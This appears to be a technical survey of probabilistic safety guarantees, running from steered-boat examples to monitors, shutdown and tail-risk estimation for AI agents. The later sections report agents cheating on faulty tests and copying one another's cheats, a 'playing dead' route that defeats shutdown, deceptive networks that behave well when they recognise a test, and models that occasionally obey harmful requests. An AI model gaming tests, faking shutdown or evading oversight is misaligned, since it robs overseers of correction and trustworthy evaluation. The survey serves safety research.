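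If V decreases by ε per step on average, the expected time to arrive is at most the initial value of V divided by ε. The paper also uses the Azuma–Hoeffding argument to show that the chance of a late arrival falls exponentially with time. This formula requires a limit on how much V can change in one step. The paper instead limits the change in the state, which cannot be right, because multiplying V by a large constant would then improve the guarantee without any change to the system.

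In the reach-avoid paper, Žikelić and colleagues added certificates for probabilities below 1. They certified success with probability 93.3% for a system with two coordinates, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for a vehicle that must avoid two obstacles. When they started from poorly trained controllers and left them unchanged, the cycle found no certificate for any of the three. Adjusting the controller and the certificate together gave 96.7% for the first system and 80.9% for the vehicle, but still produced no certificate for the pendulum. The certified bounds on the failure probability lie between 3% and 20%, far above the one in a million that a Gaussian-tail bound can reach for a simple system.

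A disturbance can knock over a pendulum that is already upright, so reaching a region does not guarantee staying in it. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) try to drop the assumption that the system cannot leave the region. They require V to decrease by at least ε on average wherever V ≥ M. Outside the region, V must also exceed M by more than it can change in one step. By their theorem, these conditions ensure that the system eventually stays in the region permanently with probability 1.

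The steered boat is a counterexample to the theorem. Let V = |x|, M = 2 and the region be |x| ≤ 8, with positions limited to |x| ≤ 10. The boat moves at most 2 metres per step, and V falls by at least 0.2 on average wherever |x| ≥ 2. V exceeds 8 outside the region, where the theorem requires only slightly more than 4. All the theorem's conditions hold, yet random gusts are certain to take the boat past 8.5 metres again and again. The conditions do prove that the boat always returns to the set where V ≤ M. But the proof limits the chance of leaving the region only during a single excursion from that set, and the boat makes an unlimited number of excursions.

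### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has reduced the computation this check needs. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous-time systems, where the average rate of change of V replaces its expected next value. The method divides the region into cells and computes, for each cell, a guaranteed bound on how badly V could violate the conditions there. Training minimizes the sum of these bounds, and if the sum reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and needs no separate check. The program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

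They measured the computation required on geometric Brownian motion, a test system whose noise grows with the state and which can be defined in any number of dimensions. Every row of the table is for a certified success probability of 95%.

| Coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

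An earlier method that checks only after training was about three times faster on a pendulum with two coordinates, but ran out of memory at three. More computation is needed when the program also has to find the controller. The largest examples of this kind have three coordinates. One of them, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours. All simulated runs of the learned controllers succeeded, so the certified 95% may be far below the true probability.

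For systems with more coordinates, Kong and colleagues test the conditions at a million randomly chosen states instead of checking every state. They adjust only the last layer of V's weights, which turns the search into a linear program. A theorem on such sampled programs then guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a small part of the region. For a system with ten coordinates, the method takes 94 seconds, and the exceptional part has at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. The reported success probability of 99.9994% follows only if the conditions hold in the exceptional part too.

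With uniform sampling, the 0.013% is a share of the region's volume, and in ten dimensions a part that small by volume can still be wide. A cube with 0.013% of the region's volume is 41% as wide as the region in every coordinate. If the exceptional part lies across the route to the target, every run might pass through it.

In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) ask from which states a system has a given chance of settling at its equilibrium. They train a neural network W to solve Zubov's equation, a differential equation whose solution is zero at the equilibrium and below 1 exactly where the chance of settling there is positive. A solver then either finds a state where W fails to decrease on average or proves that none exists.

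The trained W is unreliable near the equilibrium, so Su and colleagues use a quadratic function V there. Suppose that W decreases on average out to the level β, and V out to the level c₂, and that W brings the system to where V ≤ c₁. From a starting state x, the probability of settling is then at least

(1 − W(x)/β)(1 − c₁/c₂).

The first factor covers getting close and the second covers staying close. The example is an uncontrolled two-dimensional oscillator, for which the network certifies a larger region than a quadratic or sum-of-squares function does. The theory requires the noise to vanish at the equilibrium, so it does not cover a boat in steady random wind. The overview *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) still describes an acute need for methods that scale.

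### When the model is learned too

All of these certificates assume that the engineer knows the update rule. If the rule is learned from data, a guarantee can fail because the model is wrong, or because the disturbances are unusually bad even though the model is right. Suppose the data give a set of models that misses the true one with probability at most δ, and the exit probability is at most p under every model in the set. Then the total probability of failure is at most δ + p.

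Suppose the engineer knows that the boat's gusts are uniform but has to estimate the steering factor from 1,000 recorded steps. The estimate is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.014. The engineer chooses an upper limit for the factor and uses it as L in the Gaussian-tail bound for a single late step. The table uses the normal approximation for the estimation error, which is doubtful this far out in the tail.

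| Chance that the factor is above the limit (δ) | Upper limit | Bound if it is not (p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.932 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻³ | 0.943 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.951 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.966 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |

The best total is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ when the factor is known to be 0.9. The third column alone leaves out most of the risk in the upper rows. If a thousand boats use the same learned model, a bad model affects all of them on every voyage, while bad gusts strike a few at a time.

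Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, consider linear systems with unknown coefficients and independent, mean-zero disturbances of known maximum size. A least-squares fit gives estimates with an error radius, and model predictive control then plans a tube that contains the state for every model within that radius and every permitted disturbance. If the true model is among them, no permitted sequence of disturbances can break the constraints, so p is zero and the total failure probability is δ.

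As in a Gaussian tail bound, the error radius grows like √ln(1/δ), and it shrinks roughly like 1/√T with T data points. For a system with two coordinates, tightening δ from 1% to one in a million therefore takes at most about two and a half times as much data for the same radius. The drawback is that planning for the worst case makes the controller cautious.

The guarantee also needs a single feedback rule that stabilizes every model in the first confidence set, a suitable set for the planned tube to end in, and a feasible first plan. The formula for the radius includes the unknown size of the true coefficients, so the engineer needs an upper limit on it from another source. This weakens the paper's main claimed advantage, which is that, unlike earlier methods, it does not have to assume a bounded set of possible models.

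Siriya, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, allow nonlinear systems with a controller that learns while it runs. The next state must be the sum of a known function, an unknown combination of known functions, and independent sub-Gaussian noise. The controls have a maximum size, and the state must not be able to grow too quickly. There must also be a region where the controller can keep the state under all possible noise once its estimates are accurate enough. With additive Gaussian noise, no bounded region meets this condition.

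The controller therefore has to learn before the system escapes. For the boat in the current, this means learning how the rudder works before drifting too far for the rudder to bring it back. Siriya and colleagues calculate a time by which the estimates will be accurate and a time until which the state will stay in the region, both with high probability. If the first time comes before the second, the state stays in the region forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

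A second theorem bounds the distance from the equilibrium at each time. Half of the failure probability δ covers failed learning, and the other half covers the state exceeding the bound. The second half comes from Markov's inequality, so the long-run bound contains 1/δ. If the Lyapunov function grows like the squared distance, the radius grows like √(1/δ), the loose scaling of Chebyshev's inequality, even though the noise is sub-Gaussian.

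### How a new controller outruns its data

A model with a small error on recorded data can still be badly wrong about states that the recordings never reached. In the example of the boat in the current, the rule u = −0.4x keeps the boat within 2.5 metres of the middle, and at 2.5 metres it uses the rudder's full 1 metre per step. The rule never exceeds the rudder's limit, so recordings made under it contain no evidence that the limit exists. A model without the limit fits the data perfectly and passes every test on data held back from the same voyages.

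An engineer who trusts this model might design a new controller that takes the boat out to 6 metres. The model predicts that u = −0.4x will bring the boat from there back to 4.8 metres in one step, but the real boat moves to 6.2 metres and is probably lost. More data from the old controller would not have prevented this error.

Data can be uninformative even at the states they cover. Under u = −0.4x the boat moves as 0.8x + w, which fits a current factor of 1.2 with a full-strength rudder as well as a factor of 1.0 with a rudder half as strong. Only a different steering rule can tell the two apart. Both adaptive methods therefore add small random movements to the control. Siriya and colleagues also require each step to have at least a fixed chance of being informative about every unknown coefficient, throughout a region containing all the states the controller may visit. This must hold for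 every estimate the controller might use, since a new estimate changes how it steers. Lei and colleagues avoid the problem of unvisited states by assuming that the system is linear everywhere, which would not be true of the boat's rudder.

The same problem affects a network that learns by imitating an expert. A small mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, where it is likely to make a larger mistake. DAgger, a standard remedy, runs the learned controller, has the expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions, and retrains the network on those labels. This collects the missing data, but someone has to keep the system safe while the learned controller is running.

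*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes a tube around the expert's usual paths, lets the learner act while the state is well inside it, and otherwise gives control to the expert. In tests on four simulated machines, including a four-legged one, control passed between learner and expert much less often than with earlier methods. The tube marks familiar states, which are not necessarily the safe ones. The method also requires knowing how far along the path the system should be at each moment.

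### Guarantees from recorded runs

This method computes its tube with a program called GoTube, which only requires that the system can be run. GoTube samples starting states from a small ball, follows the path from each one, and measures how far it strays from the central path. It then uses estimated Lipschitz constants to cover the starting states between the samples, and adds samples until the tube contains all the paths with a chosen confidence.

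This confidence is closer to δ than to p. In the basic setting the system has no random shocks and the only randomness is in the choice of samples, so 99% confidence means a 1% chance that the tube is too narrow, not that 1% of runs leave it. Lemmel and colleagues set the confidence at 80%, which may be enough for deciding when to call an expert but would be weak as a safety certificate. They also print the inequality behind this confidence the wrong way round. As printed, it would mean that the tube is probably too small.

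Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does give a bound for the next run. Suppose an engineer records the boat's greatest distance from the middle on each of 999 voyages. If the next voyage is of the same kind, its greatest distance is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds all the recorded distances with probability at most 1 in 1,000. This argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, a variance proxy or any assumption about tails. The bound also covers the whole path, because each voyage counts as one observation.

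The method never extrapolates beyond the recorded voyages, so it needs 999,999 of them to certify a failure probability of one in a million. A Gaussian-tail bound can reach that level by calculation, if its constants are right. The 1 in 1,000 is also an average over the sets of 999 voyages that the engineer might have recorded. For a particular set, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is at most about 0.3%, so the guarantee again has two layers of probability.

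Here, "of the same kind" means exchangeable, so the joint probability of the recorded voyages and the next one must be the same in any order. Independent voyages with the same boat, controller, wind and method of choosing starting points are exchangeable. Voyages that share an unknown wind strength are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Voyages through an autumn of rising winds are not exchangeable, because the last is likely to be the roughest. Single steps of one voyage usually aren't either, because each position depends on the one before.

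Changing the controller breaks exchangeability even if the weather stays the same. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known change by giving more weight to recorded voyages that are more likely under the new controller than under the old one. But if every recorded voyage stayed within 2.5 metres, reweighting them gives no information about voyages that reach 6 metres. An engineer who uses the recorded distances to design a bolder controller has to record new voyages with that controller before quoting a probability for it.

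## AI agents without a known state space

The learned controllers in the previous section steered systems with a few measurable coordinates. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and continues. To extend a Gaussian-tail certificate to such an agent, an engineer would have to supply a state, a safety margin, a disturbance law and a contraction rate. There are candidates for each, but all have serious problems.

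The state has to include everything that affects what happens next: the text the agent has read, its saved notes, and the files, accounts and other agents it can affect. Text alone makes the number of states enormous, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) replaces the text with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and adds side information about the world that the model cannot see. Embeddings provide a distance between states, but two texts with similar embeddings can have very different consequences, such as an instruction to delete a backup and one to delete the original. A short list of statistics about recent behaviour is easier to monitor, but two agents with the same statistics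 may be about to do different things.

The safety margin could be the score of a classifier that rates how close the agent is to causing harm. Gaussian-tail bounds work best when the margin falls in many small steps, but an agent with access to a company's database can delete it with one command. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until a harmful command takes it to 0, and the chance of such a command is q at each step. The union bound limits the exit probability over K steps to Kq. Freedman's inequality gives a looser bound, about 2.7Kq when Kq is small, and the engineer still has to find q.

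The distribution of some disturbances to an AI agent is known exactly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token before sampling one. Other disturbances come from users, web pages and other agents, and nobody knows their distribution. Some of these come from attackers, who hide instructions in web pages or emails for the agent to read. Even token sampling is not additive noise, since a single token such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a plan.

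An agent would be contracting if small differences in its situation faded as it worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden cheat. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on an earlier problem, 70% cheated on the next one in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammates' work on the earlier problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A large part of the effect therefore persisted within a conversation, but restarting removed most of it. This comparison covers only one later problem, so it doesn't establish a contraction rate, which has to hold at every step from every state.

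### A viability index for agents

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies Aubin's viability theory to language-model agents, using statistics about an agent's behaviour as its state. Their system, RiskGate, allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by a fixed margin. The risk estimate covers drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of people, and sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that other failures, such as some forms of deception, may need further terms.

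The safe set has three limits, on drift, bias and instability. For each limit, RiskGate computes a distance, which for drift is

d = 1 − drift/limit.

The distance is 1 when there is no drift, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The viability index is a weighted average of the three distances, each first restricted to the range from −1 to 1:

index = 0.5 d(drift) + 0.3 d(bias) + 0.2 d(stability).

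Because the index is an average, it can stay positive even when one limit is broken. If the distances for bias and stability are both 0.9, drift can reach 1.9 times its limit before the index falls to zero. Marín and Chaudhary recognize this problem, and RiskGate also checks each limit separately.

To estimate the time until exit, RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extends it to zero. If the index is 0.6 and falling by 0.017 per second, the estimate is about 35 seconds. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because, apart from errors in the fit, it is never earlier than the true exit from the safe set. But a conservative warning should come early. For example, if the distances for bias and stability stay at 0.9 while the distance for drift starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.01 per operation, the agent leaves the safe set after 40 operations, but the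 first estimate is 130. The separate check marks drift as close to its limit after 10 operations, but automatic intervention requires an already broken limit, an index below 0.3 or a short estimated exit time. The index is still 0.45 when the agent leaves.

The straight line also ignores noise. The steered boat's margin has no long-run downward trend, so this method would predict no exit, although the boat is certain to hit a bank eventually. A first-passage analysis would give the distribution of the time at which the index first reaches zero, but Marín and Chaudhary leave it for later work. Brownian motion with a steady downward drift has a standard formula for this distribution. If the index starts at 0.6, falls by 0.017 per second on average and has noise of 0.05 per square root of a second, the mean time is still 35 seconds, but there is about an 11% chance that the index reaches zero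 within half that time.

Marín and Chaudhary prove one theorem about viability. RiskGate's automatic controller may keep the limits as they are, tighten them or stop the agent, but it may never loosen them. The theorem adds the stopped states to the safe set and concludes that the larger set has a non-empty viability kernel, because the controller can stop the agent whenever it reaches the edge. They call the theorem "deliberately weak", and any system with a working off switch has the same property. The boat in the current would be viable from every safe position if its crew could always drop anchor and an anchored boat counted as safe. The proof also assumes that the controller catches the agent at the edge, but one large action could carry the agent past it. Finally, the theorem counts stopping as safe, which may be wrong halfway through a series of linked payments.

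The controller can keep the agent in the original safe set without stopping it only if it corrects the agent's behaviour faster than that behaviour drifts, which Marín and Chaudhary leave as a hypothesis. Tightening a limit initially makes the index worse. With a drift of 0.12, for example, lowering the limit from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the distance from 0.4 to 0.2. Tightening helps only if blocking more actions brings the agent's behaviour back towards normal. Otherwise the controller may keep tightening until it has to stop the agent.

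The paper does not yet evaluate RiskGate quantitatively, and it gives no data on how often RiskGate would miss a failure or raise a false alarm with real agents. It compares RiskGate's mechanisms with published lists of agent failures and works through two scenarios by calculation. In one, an attacker splits a payment into small transfers. The index stays well above zero throughout, and a separate rule about sequences blocks the last transfer.

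### Shutdown in a changed environment

A stop action protects people only if the agent stops. Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and chance, and each step brings a reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the agent enters a shutdown state, it cannot leave. Gunter and colleagues prove that small enough changes preserve shutdown in two cases.

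One case is an agent whose total reward is close to the highest achievable. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy whose total reward is within ε of the optimum shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any environment that is similar enough, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, as long as no other state is too similar to shutdown. Two states are similar if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar states.

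Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can prevent shutdown entirely. In a counterexample called "playing dead", Gunter and colleagues add a state that is almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent can leave it with a tiny probability δ at each step. They then redirect every route to shutdown into this state. If δ is one in a million, the agent stays there for a million steps on average, and it would leave during only about one in 1,000 tests of 1,000 steps each. They compare the agent's behavior to that of digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. In the formal example, though, the agent cannot reach real shutdown, because the changed environment contains no route to it.

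The other case is a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with the state, such as a language model with fixed weights. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by at most the size of the change times

n/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

where n is the number of shutdown states. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. Roughly, it is the share of unfinished runs that continue for another step, and it is the nearest thing to a contraction rate in this model. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step and there is one shutdown state, the factor is 10,100. A change of size one in a million could then lower the probability of shutdown by about one percentage point. The size of a change is a sum over all states, with shifts in the embeddings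 also multiplied by the number of states. For a language model, even slight rewording of its inputs could therefore count as a very large change.

The permitted change also depends on the environment. Suppose an agent shuts down only because every step has a 1-in-N chance of ending the run. It eventually shuts down with probability 1, but it would never shut down without those transitions. Removing them is a small change if N is large, so no single tolerance works for all environments.

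Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use, and that an agent may resist shutdown or do harm before it stops. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling tests from real use, and so its embeddings of the two will be further apart.

### Noise during training

Training is easier to describe with these mathematical tools than the behaviour of a finished agent. The state is the list of the network's weights. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and the random choice of training examples adds noise. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, models this as the diffusion

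dQ = −∇J(Q) dt + σ dW,

where Q is the vector of weights, J is the loss and ∇J is its gradient. The unsafe region A contains the weights that would make the network behave unacceptably, for example by putting hidden backdoors into the code it writes. A gap in the loss serves as the safety margin, because every point in A must have a loss at least a certain amount above the minimum.

The contraction rate comes from strong convexity. This means that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m > 0 in every direction, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Oberman proves that the probability of being in A at time t is then at most

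π(A) + √(χ² π(A)) e^(−mt).

Here π(A) is the long-run probability of A, and χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from the long-run one.

The second term matters because training may pass through the unsafe region on its way to the minimum. In Oberman's example with one weight, Q, the loss is Q²/2, training starts at Q = 10 and the unsafe region is the interval from 4 to 6. In the long run, the probability that the weight is in that interval is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but at time ln 2 it is 75%, about 24,000 times as high.

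The loss of a real network has many valleys, so it is not strongly convex. Oberman treats strong convexity as a model of late training within one valley. A weaker condition that allows bounded bumps in the valley is also enough, but the guaranteed rate then falls exponentially with the height of the bumps. A bump of height 5σ² can divide the rate by e¹⁰, so the bound may take 22,000 times as long to become useful.

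It is also a strong assumption that the loss of every unsafe network exceeds the minimum by some gap. For a loss with equal curvature in every direction, noise alone keeps the average long-run loss above the minimum by σ²/4 per weight. One of Oberman's bounds on π(A) is informative only if the gap exceeds this amount summed over all weights, so every unsafe network must have a higher loss than a typical network at the end of training. As Oberman points out, a deceptive network with a low loss violates the assumption by definition.

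Another bound on π(A) falls exponentially with the number of weights, and Oberman says this holds for regions defined by a fixed number of weights. That cannot be right for the loss |Q|²/2. With this loss the weights are independent in the long run, so at a given noise level, the first weight is as likely to exceed some limit in a network with ten weights as in one with a billion.

All these bounds limit the probability that the system is in the unsafe region at a given time, not the probability that it ever enters that region. That may be enough if developers release only the final network, but not if they also use versions saved during training.

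### Agents that copy one another

Agents are not independent when they read one another's work. To test how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

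Vaid's controlled experiments also provide evidence that agents copy their teammates' cheating, which helps because agents with cheating neighbours might differ from the others in some other way. When the record of teammates' work contained a single accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it contained none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 58% and 17%.

Dependence of this size can ruin a safety argument based on redundancy. Suppose harm occurs only if three agents all cheat. If each cheats independently with probability 2%, the chance that all three do is 8 in a million. If the first cheats with probability 2% and each of the others then follows with probability 44%, the chance is about 4 in 1,000, nearly 500 times as high.

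Rejecting cheats does not necessarily stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The spread also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

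### What failure-free tests can show

Results with no failures, like these last two, are still consistent with a positive failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, N trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After N trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/N. One failure in N trials raises this limit to about 4.7/N.

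For the 84 cases with Claude Opus 5.5, the limit is about 3.5%. To show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would still fail about once a day.

If the 3,055 agents were independent, the result would limit the chance that an agent cheats to 0.1%, but agents in the same network saw one another's code. If only the 12 networks are independent, the result limits the chance of any cheating in a network to about 22%. Running more copies of an agent in the same network may therefore add much less evidence than running the same number of independent agents.

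The trials must also resemble real use, and the tester must recognize any failure. If an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, more trials of the same kind do not help.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to estimate the probabilities of rare failures from a network's weights instead of from repeated runs. In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour and train the network to handle them safely. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that this search can miss failures that are extremely rare or that a deceptive network avoids when it classifies an input as a test. But even a deceptive network would sometimes fail to distinguish tests from real use, so its chance of failing in a test should be higher than a benign network's. An estimate could reveal this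 difference without being very precise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a network's structure could help estimate very small probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent, because if one hidden cause produced all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

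An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested small language models. It compared methods based on the models' internal activations with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. When the Alignment Research Center made its statement on tail risk, it had not yet outperformed importance sampling. But importance sampling is of little use when nobody can find a single bad input, which is the situation the programme is meant to address.

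The programme now aims for the matching sampling principle, the center's conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation would be meant for the algorithm, and people might not be able to understand it. The center expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they have more structure.

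The center's May 2026 results achieve this for one class of untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm starts with the input distribution and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian.

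To reach a typical error of ε on a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem requires polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small ε. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to match the accuracy of sampling. It often took longer to run, though, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware.

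The algorithm's advantage is larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. With the computation for a million samples, it could estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸. A million runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is likely below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

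These estimates are not certificates, because the theorem limits only the average error over random choices of weights, and a particular network's failure probability could be higher than its estimate. The input distribution must also have an exact mathematical description, and the emails and web pages an agent reads have none. The algorithm also leaves out specific higher-order cumulants that training can make important. The center hopes to give the algorithm extra information about which ones to track and to update this information at each training step. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. The center and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, organized a 2026 contest to estimate the outputs of networks from their weights.

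A different method, described in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, already works on a trained language model. It predicts which harmful requests the model Qwen 3 4B will occasionally obey. The method blends the model's output scores with those of a second model. For each request, it measures how often the blends obey, using blends where obedience is common, and extrapolates the trend back to the original model. The test used requests that the original model had refused in all of 100 runs, and the task was to predict which of them it would obey at least once in 100,000. The method distinguished them as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not whether it gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate. The extrapolation could also miss a failure whose cause has no effect on the blends.
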